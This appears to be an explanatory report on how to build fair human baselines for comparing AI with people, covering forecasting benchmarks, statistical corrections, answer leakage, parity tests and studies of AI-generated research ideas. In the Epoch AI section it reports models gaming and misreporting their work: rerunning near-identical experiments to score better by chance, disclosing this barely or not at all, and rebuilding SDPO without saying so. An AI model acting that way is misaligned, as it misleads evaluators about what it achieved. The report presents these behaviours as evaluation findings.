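Cassi was level with a group of superforecasters but behind every individual Pro. One possible reason is that the Pros put in more effort, since they were competing in a live tournament, while the superforecasters answered their questions in a single session. The questions were also different, and the Cassi entry that did well on ForecastBench dates from May, after the Pros' spring tournament had closed. The lowest-ranked Pro beat Cassi's bot by only about one point per question, which could easily be luck. So "AI matches elite forecasters" and "every elite forecaster beat this AI" could both be accurate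 reports about the same company's system a few months apart.

The Institute planned to collect new superforecasts in fall 2026, which would remove much of the need to extrapolate. In October, Harford wrote that the Institute was still gathering human forecasts. In late November, Alexander, who had recently spoken to people at the Institute, still cited the July post as evidence. Until new results come out, the parity claim depends on the 2024 forecasts.

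### How the public fell down the ranking

The median public forecaster used to rank second on ForecastBench, behind the superforecasters. By October 2025 it had dropped to 22nd because about 20 AI entries had overtaken it, though the public's forecasts hadn't become less accurate.

A rank like this can exaggerate the change. If 20 companies entered nearly identical systems that were all slightly better than the public, the public would fall 20 places. Scores are more informative. Harford gives 62.8 for the public and 68.8 for the best specialized AI, so the best AI has closed almost all of the gap between the public and the superforecasters, who score 68.9.

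LLMs without special tuning scored a little over 61, slightly below the public. The public still fell to 22nd place, partly because some of the entries that overtook it had market prices to copy, as GPT-4.5 did. The claim that AI forecasts better than the public is therefore well supported for specialized systems, but not for every chatbot.

An index of 68.9 is also far from perfect. As Harford explains, a forecaster would get that score by giving 68.9% to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't. The best people and the best AI both score well below 75, the midpoint between an uninformed 50 and a perfect 100.

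### What each comparison supports today

Alexander wrote in November that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional forecasting questions. "Equal" is a reasonable summary if top human performance means the superforecaster median or the combined forecast of ten Pros. Two different tests support this, one of which compares people and AI on the same questions. "Beat" is harder to defend except on dataset questions, where many AI systems probably do beat top human performance.

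The best single bots now perform in the same range as individual Pros, but there is no good evidence that a bot would do better than one of the best Pros.

The public is the more relevant comparison group for someone who would otherwise rely on an ordinary person's guess, and a specialized AI is very likely the better choice on questions like ForecastBench's. The Cup is less useful for this decision because its whole-field ranking mixes accuracy with participation, and because its regulars are keen hobbyists who are probably better at forecasting than most people's colleagues.

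Matching the best human forecasters doesn't guarantee a good forecast, because people and AI can make the same mistake. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem (one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics) that year, but AI solved one within months.

Comparisons with these groups have not shown how well AI can predict what a company most needs to know about a new product, which is how much the product would sell if the company launched it. This is a conditional forecast because it depends on a decision nobody has made yet. About a year ago, the Institute tested such questions and found that AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to think AI is still worse at them than top superforecasters, and they are preparing an experiment to measure the gap.

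## What makes a comparison between people and AI fair

Even with the right comparison group, a badly designed test can favor one side. Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines and recommend standards for designing, running and reporting them. In a summary for general readers, they say most of the comparisons they examined aren't very trustworthy. Many included too few people, and in others the people and the AI were doing different tasks.

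Reports often omit basic facts about how people were tested. *HumanVQA* (2026) audits 101 tests of AI models that work with images. Only 49 of them report a human baseline, and just one of those states a time limit for the people. Readers of the other 48 can't tell whether people had ten seconds or ten minutes, so they can't check whether the comparison was fair.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, addresses most of these gaps. Developers who follow it report how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. They also report any differences between the human test and the AI's. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, adds in its *Best Practice* guidance that human baselines "should themselves be statistically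 robust".

### The date and the working conditions

According to Dominus, the July 2026 claim that AI had reached parity with superforecasters relied on forecasts that 39 superforecasters made on a single day in July 2024. Good Judgment objected to this "frozen human baseline" later in July 2026, saying that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts.

In April, Good Judgment complained that the superforecasters had faced many questions under severe time pressure. It added that AI developers can now prepare for the dataset questions, whose format and sources were new to the superforecasters in 2024. Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in the comparison, says that in its client work AI hasn't matched superforecasters, but admits that the sample is small.

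The point about teamwork is the strongest, given the results of the Good Judgment Project's trials. It is less clearly unfair that people can't update their forecasts, since ForecastBench also takes only one forecast per market question from AI.

The age of the human forecasts matters mainly because people and AI have answered different questions. Dominus checked one way this could have distorted the result. Forecasters tend to do better against the market when its price is close to 50%, and the superforecasters' questions had a different mix of prices from the AI's. Correcting for the mix would have increased the superforecasters' lead over the market only slightly, from 0.0173 to 0.0179. The check doesn't cover dataset questions, though.

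Using more recent human forecasts doesn't necessarily favor people either. In the same July post, Good Judgment praised Metaculus for keeping its human baseline current and pointed out that the Pros led AI "by a large margin". Within six weeks, Metaculus published its spring results, in which the Pros and AI performed almost equally well.

The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't seem to have answered Good Judgment directly, though it had already listed the age of the human forecasts as one of its own caveats. It planned to collect new superforecasts, update the dataset questions, and add questions that need more than a yes-or-no probability, which would address some of the complaints.

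Good Judgment expects that another round like the last one would only "reset the clock". It would prefer a continuing public competition in which people and AI update their forecasts on questions that real decision-makers nominate.

### The same questions

Lu's study shows why a human score from another test is a poor substitute for a human baseline. OpenAI's o3 model had a Brier score of 0.1352 on Lu's questions, which was better than the 0.149 a human crowd scored in one earlier study but worse than the 0.121 from another. Neither crowd had answered the questions o3 was given, and Lu warns that the scores aren't directly comparable. A writer could report that AI beat the crowd or lost to it, depending on which earlier study they chose.

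The study's comparison with expert forecasters is more reliable because Metaculus had paid them to answer some of the same questions as the AI.

### The same statistical treatment

In September 2024, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, announced a forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine and described it as superhuman. According to *AI forecasting bots incoming*, the bot was tested on 177 Metaculus questions whose outcomes were already known, including whether Israel would attack Iran before May 1, 2024.

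| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Bot, before a statistical correction | 0.0999 |
| Human crowd | 0.0952 |
| Bot, after the correction | 0.0934 |

The bot did worse than the crowd until its developers corrected its forecasts, and they didn't correct the crowd's.

The correction, called Platt scaling, usually moves forecasts away from 50%. A simple version multiplies each forecast's log odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), by a constant. With a constant of 1.73, a 70% forecast becomes 81% and a 30% forecast becomes 19%.

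This correction helps forecasters who are too cautious. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance to events that happen 80% of the time, the correction improves their expected Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16. But if the events happen 70% of the time, it worsens the score from 0.21 to 0.22.

Developers can reasonably build such a correction into an AI system. But combined human forecasts are also often too cautious, and the Good Judgment Project improved its own by pushing them toward 0% or 100%. The crowd might therefore have kept its lead with the same correction.

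The corrected bot's lead was also very small. Suppose that on one question the bot gave 90% to what happened and the crowd gave 70%. If just that one event had gone the other way, the crowd would have been ahead overall. The forecasting researcher Danny Halawi informally tested the claim on other questions and couldn't reproduce it. One forum reader complained that the technical report had "no details whatsoever".

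The episode is little guide to today's AI, which has much better evidence behind it, but the same problem can arise with any system. *AIA Forecaster* reports that its AI scored 0.1140 before correction, behind the superforecasters' 0.1110, and 0.1076 afterward. The developers also corrected the superforecasters' forecasts. The AI still did better, even when they used the constant that gave the superforecasters their best score, so unequal correction doesn't explain its lead.

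The method of combining people's answers can matter just as much. On the same questions, the general public's median answers scored 0.145 and its mean answers scored 0.159. An AI that scored 0.150 would do worse than the public's median but better than its mean.

### How answers leak into backtests

Live tests can take months, so researchers often use backtests instead. The human forecasts in these tests usually date from before the outcome, so any leaked information helps only the AI.

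An AI tested on past questions can sometimes work out the answer from the question itself. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so an AI that knows it is being tested in 2025, on questions whose outcomes are already known, can infer that the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 10% of the questions in one test set were trivial for this kind of reason.

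Search engines leak answers too, even when researchers restrict results by date. A web page can keep its original date after someone updates it. *ForecastGym* (2026) tested the date filters of three search providers and found leaks in all of them. One provider, Exa, gave no date for 61% of its results, and its filter let them all through. With Exa's results, Google's Gemini had a Brier score of 0.080, far better than any model or even the market achieved with evidence collected live.

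The AI may also remember the outcome from its training data. Some researchers tell models to ignore anything they learned after a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this instruction on nine models and 477 forecasting questions. The instruction removed only 48% of the advantage the models had on questions whose answers they had probably seen.

Those questions might have been easier, so another comparison tested two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, better than the 0.204 scored by GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September. On later questions, which neither model's training data covered, GPT-5.1 did slightly better, so DeepSeek's earlier lead probably came from having the answers in its training data.

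Checking the AI's written reasoning wouldn't have revealed the problem. With the instruction in place, more than 98% of the explanations didn't refer to later events, but the forecasts still benefited from what the models knew about them.

The leak was much smaller for business questions, where the instruction removed 91% of the models' advantage, compared with 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that heavy news coverage makes knowledge of famous events harder to suppress. A backtest on obscure products may therefore be safer than one on elections, but one on a product as famous as the iPhone probably wouldn't be.

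Human forecasts can also leak to the AI. Many test questions come from public forecasting sites, so an AI may find people's forecasts online or in its training data. Paleka and colleagues point out that claiming the AI matches human performance is then circular, because it may just be copying those forecasts.

*AIA Forecaster* estimates that about 1.65% of the AI's search results leaked later information. As a precaution, the paper recalculates the AI's score as if it had answered 50% on every question with at least five suspicious results. The score worsened from 0.1159 to 0.1166, much less than the AI's lead of 0.0034 over the superforecasters.

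That is reassuring but not conclusive, because the developers used an AI checker to find the leaks, and it can miss some. When people reviewed 502 of its decisions, they found 25 leaks, nine of which the checker had missed. The developers also ran a live test, which rules out leaks of this kind, but it compared the AI with market prices rather than superforecasters.

### Information, time and pay

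Giving people and AI the same information is a good way to test who judges it better. But it can keep people from doing their usual research, as it did with the investors in the Kickstarter tournament.

Limiting information can hurt AI even more. In the live test of *AIA Forecaster*, the AI scored 0.1002 on 64 markets when it could search the web, slightly better than the market's 0.1111. Without search, it scored 0.3609, which is worse than saying 50% every time. A researcher who banned search to simplify the test would have concluded that the AI couldn't forecast.

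A company choosing between its analysts and an AI needs a different test, in which both work as they normally would. The analysts can talk to colleagues and customers, and the AI can search and run many times. If the AI wins this test but loses when both have the same information, its advantage probably comes from finding more evidence, not from judging it better. Few researchers run both tests.

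Equal time and equal budgets can mislead too. Suppose each side can spend $50 per question. A professional who charges $100 an hour gets 30 minutes, while an AI that costs $1 per run can average 50 runs. This is a fair test of value for money, but a poor test of how well the professional can forecast.

Researchers who want to make a claim about human ability should give people enough time to do their best work and reward them for accuracy. They should also say whether people could use AI, because a result with AI allowed isn't a baseline for unaided people, and a result without it may understate what professionals can do today.

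### Why no significant difference isn't equality

A small test can easily miss a real difference. The bot team's spring 2026 score against the Pros had a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37. That range includes zero, but it also includes −4, so the Pros could have had a real lead. Metaculus says the result "should not be confused with a tie".

An equivalence test is designed to support a claim of parity. It works as follows:

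1. Before the test, researchers choose a margin, which is the largest difference they would consider unimportant. Suppose they choose 5 points. If the Pros gave 80% to something that happened, bots trailing by 5 points would typically have given it about 76%.
2. After the test, they calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference. (It is 90% and not 95% because the method checks each end of the margin separately, with a 5% risk of error at each.) For the spring tournament, this interval runs from about −4.3 to 1.8.
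3. If the whole interval lies inside the margin, the researchers can conclude that the two sides are equal for practical purposes. Otherwise, they haven't shown parity.

The spring result would pass with a margin of 5 points and fail with a margin of 3. Researchers therefore have to choose the margin before they see the result, because anyone who chooses it afterward can get whichever answer they prefer.

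The summer result was closer to zero but less precise. The figures Wilson reports imply a 90% interval from roughly −5.6 to 5, so the result would fail even with a margin of 5.

A narrow margin requires many more questions. If the two teams were really equal and scores varied as much as they did in spring, a test with a 3-point margin would need about 310 questions for an 80% chance of passing, and a test with a 2-point margin would need about 700. The spring comparison had only 99.

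The right margin depends on how people will use the result. A company that wants to save money might accept an AI that is slightly worse than its analysts. It wouldn't mind if the AI were better, so it needs to check only the lower end of the interval.

### Picking the best of many systems

The top system in a large field is usually partly lucky. Suppose 20 bots are all as good as the Pros, their errors are independent, and each bot's score is as uncertain as the bot team's was in spring. The top bot will then appear to beat the Pros by about 3.4 points on average.

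Early rankings are especially unreliable. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard. By mid-April, three of the four had fallen below the superforecasters as more questions resolved, according to Good Judgment. The early headlines were premature, but AI was improving, and by July many AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on the leaderboard.

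Some strategies make a forecaster more likely to win by luck. Paleka and colleagues describe an AI that guesses the outcome of an election and bases all its other forecasts on that guess. Suppose 100 questions all depend on an election with even odds. A sensible forecaster says 50% each time and scores 0.25, where lower is better. A gambler who says 90% or 10%, depending on the guess, scores 0.01 if the guess is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, for an average of 0.41. If ten gamblers guess at random, about five will finish far ahead of the sensible forecaster, even though gambling is the worse strategy.

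Retesting the winner on new questions solves most of this problem, provided that the new questions don't all depend on the same event. Metaculus does something similar when it picks its bot team using questions that the Pros don't answer. People should be retested too, because if researchers choose the best of ten analysts after seeing the results, that analyst's score will also be inflated.

### A checklist for a fair comparison

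- **People:** Report how many took part, how the researchers recruited them and what relevant experience they had.
- **Questions:** Give both sides the same questions at the same time, before anyone knows the answers.
- **Leaks:** In a backtest, use events from after the AI's training data ends, and save the search results so that others can check them.
- **Copying:** Hide the human forecasts from the AI. If one side sees a market price, show it to the other.
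- **Conditions:** Report the time, pay, information and tools that each side had, and whether people could work together, update their forecasts or use AI.
- **Treatment:** Combine and correct both sides' forecasts in the same way, or report the results with and without each correction.
- **Parity:** Choose a margin before the test, and use enough questions to have a good chance of passing if the two sides are equal.
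- **Selection:** Name the AI system and the people in advance, or retest the winners on new questions.

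## Choosing a human baseline for claims about inventing and judging

Inventing and judging seldom produce an outcome that researchers can use to score both people and AI. To test AI on these tasks, they need people to compete against it, and usually other people to decide which answers are good.

Tests of invention also compare AI with very different people. Some require it to match one of the most famous scientists in history, while others compare it with a successful research team, a group of recruited researchers or a class of students.

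### A test that almost everyone would fail

Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, has proposed training an AI only on what people knew by 1911 and testing whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," Hassabis said, according to Asiae's *DeepMind CEO*.

The comparison group here is essentially one person. Hardly any physicist working in 1911 could have derived the theory, so success would show a great deal, but an AI that failed might still be as inventive as nearly all of them. The test is far more demanding than definitions of AGI that refer to an educated adult or a good professional.

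It's slightly easier than it sounds, though. Einstein had already proposed in 1907 that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and by 1911 he had used the idea to predict that gravity bends light. An AI trained on everything known by then would start with Einstein's own first steps. But it would have much less text to learn from than today's models, so it might fail for lack of training data.

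*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing whether an AI can independently rediscover known scientific breakthroughs. Using several breakthroughs would make it harder to succeed by luck. Failures would be more informative if the list also included easier discoveries that several people made independently.

### Matching one successful team

Epoch AI chose a much more recent invention as its reference, a method called SDPO that human researchers had recently published. It asked two AI models to invent a better way of refining a language model after its main training, then compared their results with SDPO (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model had 3,000 hours of time on GPUs (the chips used for this work) and no internet access, and neither had seen the SDPO paper.

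On a generous reading, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But its method made training much slower, and adjusting for that reduced the figure to 15%. Owen's full report puts Anthropic's Fable 5 at 2%, which the summary describes as a failure to improve performance. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments to get a better score by chance. Fable 5's write-up mentioned this only in passing, and Sol didn't mention it.

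The human baseline is a single method that worked. Other researchers have presumably spent as much computing time on ideas that failed, but the comparison leaves them out. If only one team in 20 could find an improvement as large as SDPO's with 3,000 GPU-hours, a typical team would fall well short of it too. The test shows that these models couldn't match a successful team. To find out whether the models did worse than a typical team, Epoch AI would have to give several teams the same task and computing time, and count the failures.

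Epoch AI also tested newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without mentioning it, but still fell short of the original. So even with a good idea, the models had trouble making it work.

Fable 5 did much better in Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which tested 18 models on reducing the number of steps needed to train a small language model. The starting method took 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 reduced this to 2,726, closing 81.7% of the gap, while Sol closed 35.9%. Both tests compare AI with some of the best human work, so the difference between 2% and 81.7% probably comes mostly from the task. Prime Intellect found that the successful techniques all resembled existing methods, so its test rewards careful tuning more than invention.

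Another option is to have the human inventors grade the AI. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors assessed the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results. Because the papers were unpublished, the AI could not have seen the answers. But authors may judge an approach too harshly when it differs from their own, and two papers are too few to conclude much from about AI research in general.

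### Ideas from recruited researchers

Recruiting researchers and asking each for an idea avoids comparing AI only with successful human ideas. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, paid 49 researchers who study language technology $300 each to write one idea within ten days. An AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics, and 79 researchers rated the proposals without knowing whether a person or the AI had written them.

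The reviewers rated the AI's ideas 5.64 for novelty on a ten-point scale and the researchers' ideas 4.84. The overall scores, 4.85 for the AI's ideas and 4.68 for the researchers', were too close to show that either set was better.

The study in effect compared the AI's top-ranked ideas with the researchers' typical ones. On average, the researchers placed their submitted idea in the top 43% of those they had worked on, and 37 of the 49 had thought of it on the spot. The AI drafted 4,000 ideas per topic, and a ranking program picked the most promising. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) notes that the study compared two specific ways of generating and selecting ideas.

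In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas, 19 from people and 24 from the AI. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each, and a new group of reviewers rated the finished projects.

| Average score out of 10 | People's ideas | AI's ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, predicted from the proposal | 4.83 | 6.00 |
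| Effectiveness, judged from the results | 4.78 | 4.13 |
| Overall, as a proposal | 4.60 | 5.38 |
| Overall, as a finished project | 3.97 | 3.41 |

The AI's overall score fell by 1.35 points more than the researchers' score, which is very unlikely to be luck (p = 0.004). The researchers' final lead is much less certain (p = 0.175). It becomes statistically significant if each of the 181 reviews counts as an independent data point, but four or five reviews of the same project provide little evidence about how the next idea will turn out.

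Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so these results are now mainly of historical interest as a measure of AI. They are still a good reason to distrust ratings of untested ideas, because anyone who had stopped after the first round would have concluded that the AI's ideas were at least as good as the researchers'.

### Longer descriptions look more creative

The AI's proposals were also longer, averaging 1,186 words against 902, which could have raised their ratings. Kornish and Jones studied nine sets of ideas, from insurance to cake frosting, and found that longer descriptions got higher ratings for creativity, with a correlation of 0.34. Length was less strongly correlated with purchase intent, at 0.14.

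They then ran experiments to test whether length causes the higher ratings. Their explanation is that a longer description makes an idea seem more complex, and therefore more novel, even if the extra words add no substance.

In the first study by Si and colleagues, the AI's proposals and the researchers' differed in length by about 1.2 standard deviations. By a rough calculation, a gap of that size with a correlation of 0.34 would raise the AI's novelty rating by about 0.5 points, well over half of its lead.

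The true effect was probably smaller. Kornish and Jones found that each extra word matters less as descriptions get longer, and they studied mostly short ideas rated by the public. Some of the AI's extra words may also have described useful details. Si and colleagues rewrote every proposal in the same style, and in a small check, experts couldn't tell AI ideas from human ones, but the rewriting didn't make the proposals equally long.

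Kornish and Jones recommend making all ideas the same length or adjusting the ratings for length. A study of AI ideas should do one of these, because a model can easily write as much as its user wants.

### Average ideas and best ideas

A company that needs one product doesn't care about the quality of the ideas it throws away. Suppose people and an AI each come up with five ideas, whose true values on a ten-point scale are as follows (the figures are invented).

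| Source | Value of each idea | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 | 5.2 | 9 |
| AI | 6, 6, 6, 7, 7 | 6.4 | 7 |

The AI's ideas are better on average, but the best idea is a person's. Which list the company should use depends on how well it can recognize the best idea. It should use the AI's list if it picks at random, and the people's list if it always recognizes the best idea. If it sometimes recognizes the best idea and otherwise picks at random, the people's list is better when it recognizes the best idea more than 37.5% of the time.

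Reviewers may not be able to pick out the best ideas from proposals. In the second study by Si and colleagues, most ratings of the proposals were only weakly correlated with ratings of the finished projects, and for the AI's ideas the correlation for excitement was negative. If a company's reviewers are no better than this, the average idea is a better guide than the best idea to what the company will end up with.

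An AI can also produce many more than five ideas. If one in every 100 of its ideas were worth a 9, the chance of getting at least one would be about 5% with five ideas and 87% with 200. But the ideas have to be different, and only about 200 of the 4,000 that Si and colleagues generated for each topic weren't near-duplicates.

More recent AI systems also produce repetitive ideas. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) found that, within a research area, AI ideas varied 7.5% less than human papers. But a set of ideas with little variety can still include outstanding ones. In the first study by Si and colleagues, the highest novelty score was 8.33 for an AI idea and 7 for a human idea.

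Sometimes the same side has both the better average idea and more of the best ideas. In *Ideas Are Dimes a Dozen*, Girotra, Meincke and colleagues (2023) compared 200 ideas from university students with 200 from GPT-4, all for products that would sell to students for under $50. Consumers' average stated chance of buying was about 40% for the students' ideas and 47% to 49% for GPT-4's, depending on whether GPT-4 had seen examples of good ideas. GPT-4 also produced 35 of the 40 highest-rated ideas.

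The people in that study were students taking a product design course, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 had better ideas than professional designers. And nobody made or sold the products, so the result shows only which ideas consumers said they liked.

### Published papers as the human baseline

Newer studies compare AI ideas with papers that researchers went on to publish. This is cheaper than recruiting researchers, and the papers contain ideas that people took seriously enough to work on. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six AI models the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computing, then compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with papers published between January and August 2026.

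The researchers measured how often the ideas in human papers had a counterpart among the AI proposals, giving more weight to rarer kinds of overlap. For the human baseline, they measured how often the 2026 papers had counterparts among one another. The AI proposals reached 18% of that baseline. They were much more likely to share a paper's problem or motivation than its approach.

However, an AI that produces the same kinds of ideas as researchers doesn't necessarily produce good ones. Llama 4 Scout's proposals matched more human ideas than any other model's, but human reviewers rated them lowest. Like an AI that imitates a consumer panel, an AI that imitates researchers may reproduce their weak ideas as well as their good ones.

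The ratings are therefore the better evidence on quality. Eleven reviewers rated 96 AI proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without knowing their source. On a 100-point scale, the AI proposals averaged 38.5 overall and the papers 49.5. The gap was larger for expected success, where the AI proposals averaged 50.4 and the papers 70.7. The highest-rated model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, averaged 46.9 overall, but on only about 16 proposals.

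The comparison favors the human papers in two ways. The researchers had already had a chance to abandon ideas that didn't work, whereas nobody had tried the AI's ideas. Reviewers also labeled the AI proposals as AI-generated in 86% of reviews, compared with 39% for the human papers, so a dislike of AI writing may have lowered the AI proposals' scores. In addition, none of the six models was among the strongest available, so the study probably understates what AI can do today.

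*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) shows how much selection can change such a result. It scored how closely AI ideas matched the human paper on the same subject. The average score was 0.15 across all the ideas and 0.29 for the closest idea per paper. But the researchers needed the human paper to identify the closest idea. A laboratory choosing its next project wouldn't have that paper, so 0.29 is an upper limit on the average score it could get by selecting from the same ideas.

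### How often experts agree

In judging tasks, researchers often treat an expert's verdict as the correct answer. An AI's score then depends partly on how often experts agree with each other. If two experts give the same yes-or-no verdict 70% of the time, an AI that agrees with one of them 68% of the time does almost as well as the other expert, even though 68% sounds mediocre.

Agreement can exceed 70%, though. If the experts are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, each must be right about 82% of the time, since 0.82² + 0.18² is about 0.70. A perfect judge would then agree with each expert 82% of the time. An AI that agrees with each expert 68% of the time would be right about 78% of the time, slightly less often than the experts.

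But experts' mistakes are often not independent. If two experts both prefer longer proposals, they will agree more often without being any more accurate, and an AI can raise its score by preferring longer proposals too.

NeurIPS, a large AI conference, has twice measured how consistent its reviewing is by sending some papers to two separate committees. In 2014, the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that they disagreed about 23% in 2021. It estimates that about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if the conference had repeated the process.

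At a conference that accepts a quarter of its submissions, a reviewer who rejected everything would agree with the committee 75% of the time, so agreement of 77% is not much better. A balanced measure gives accepted and rejected papers equal weight, so rejecting everything scores 50%. Si and colleagues report that the 2021 committees' agreement was 66% on that measure.

Their own reviewers, who saw only proposals, agreed with each other just 56.1% of the time on a similar measure. The best AI judge agreed with the reviewers 53.3% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, so the reviewers beat chance by 6.1 points and the AI by 3.3, or 54% as much. Dividing the raw scores would put the AI at 95% of the human level, but that ignores chance. The AI also had a slightly easier test, because its target was the average of all the reviews of an idea, while the human figure compares one half of the reviewers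 with the other half.

The same AI judge did much better with conference papers. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, both rewritten as proposals, it picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time. A result on conference submissions is therefore weak evidence of how well an AI will judge raw ideas.

Studies from 2026 suggest that AI still has trouble judging ideas. Zhong and colleagues cite work in which AI judges disagreed with experts about novelty, did worse than experts at comparing proposals and rated unsound ideas as sound. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* describes a specialized tool whose novelty scores had a rank correlation of 0.384 with experts' ratings of 93 ideas. GPT-5 Mini, a small general-purpose model, scored 0.385, so the specialized tool had no measurable advantage.

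AI does better when the criteria are specific. The Decoder's *AI struggles to match human researchers in paper replication test* reports that an AI grader from OpenAI matched human judgments with 84% accuracy when checking whether attempts to reproduce a paper met a list of requirements. A cheaper version managed 83%, at $66 per paper instead of $830. Both versions are old now. We would need to know how often two people agree on the same requirements to tell whether 84% is as good as a human grader.

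Even perfect agreement among experts wouldn't show that they are right. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) followed the papers from the 2014 conference for seven years. Review scores had no correlation with later citations among accepted papers but some correlation among rejected ones, so the reviewers seem to have been better at spotting weak papers than at picking out the strongest. Citations are a crude measure of a paper's value, but they provide a check that doesn't rely on more reviewers of the same kind.

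### Predicting the results of studies

Some expert judgments can be checked against an outcome. A researcher who thinks an experiment will work can say so before anyone runs it, which makes the judgment a forecast.

In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked 208 academic experts to predict how hard people would work at a dull typing task under 15 different incentives, such as higher pay or a donation to charity. The average of their forecasts was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts. Senior academics and those with more citations were no more accurate than the rest.

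As a group, the experts were better than non-experts at predicting the amount of effort, but no better at ranking the incentives from least to most effective. A study of AI could therefore find that it beat only non-experts, or both groups, depending on whether the researchers asked for amounts or a ranking.

*Large Language Models Surpass Human Experts in Predicting Neuroscience Results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) compared AI models with 171 neuroscience experts on the same task. Both had to choose between the real summary of a recent neuroscience paper and a version altered to give a different result. The AI models were right 81.4% of the time on average, and the experts 63.4%. Counting only answers from people who knew the most about the topic raised the human figure to 66.2%.

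That is a large lead over individual experts, but a panel might have come closer. A majority vote of nine such experts would be right about 80% of the time if their mistakes were independent, and less often if they tended to make the same ones.

The task is also easier than predicting an experiment from scratch. The summaries include the background and methods, and someone has already narrowed the possible results to two. A model might choose correctly because one version reads less naturally, or because its result doesn't fit the way the authors introduced it. Someone planning a new experiment wouldn't have these clues.

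*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) used a task closer to choosing what to work on. People and AI saw two research ideas with the same goal and predicted which would score better in tests. On ideas about language technology, 25 experts were right 48.9% of the time, no better than guessing. An AI system trained on thousands of earlier pairs was right 64.4% of the time. OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, lacked that training and did no better than guessing.

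The trained system clearly beat the experts but was still wrong about one time in three. It was right 63.6% of the time on unpublished ideas, including some written by AI. That result matters because all the other pairs came from published papers, which leave out many failed ideas.
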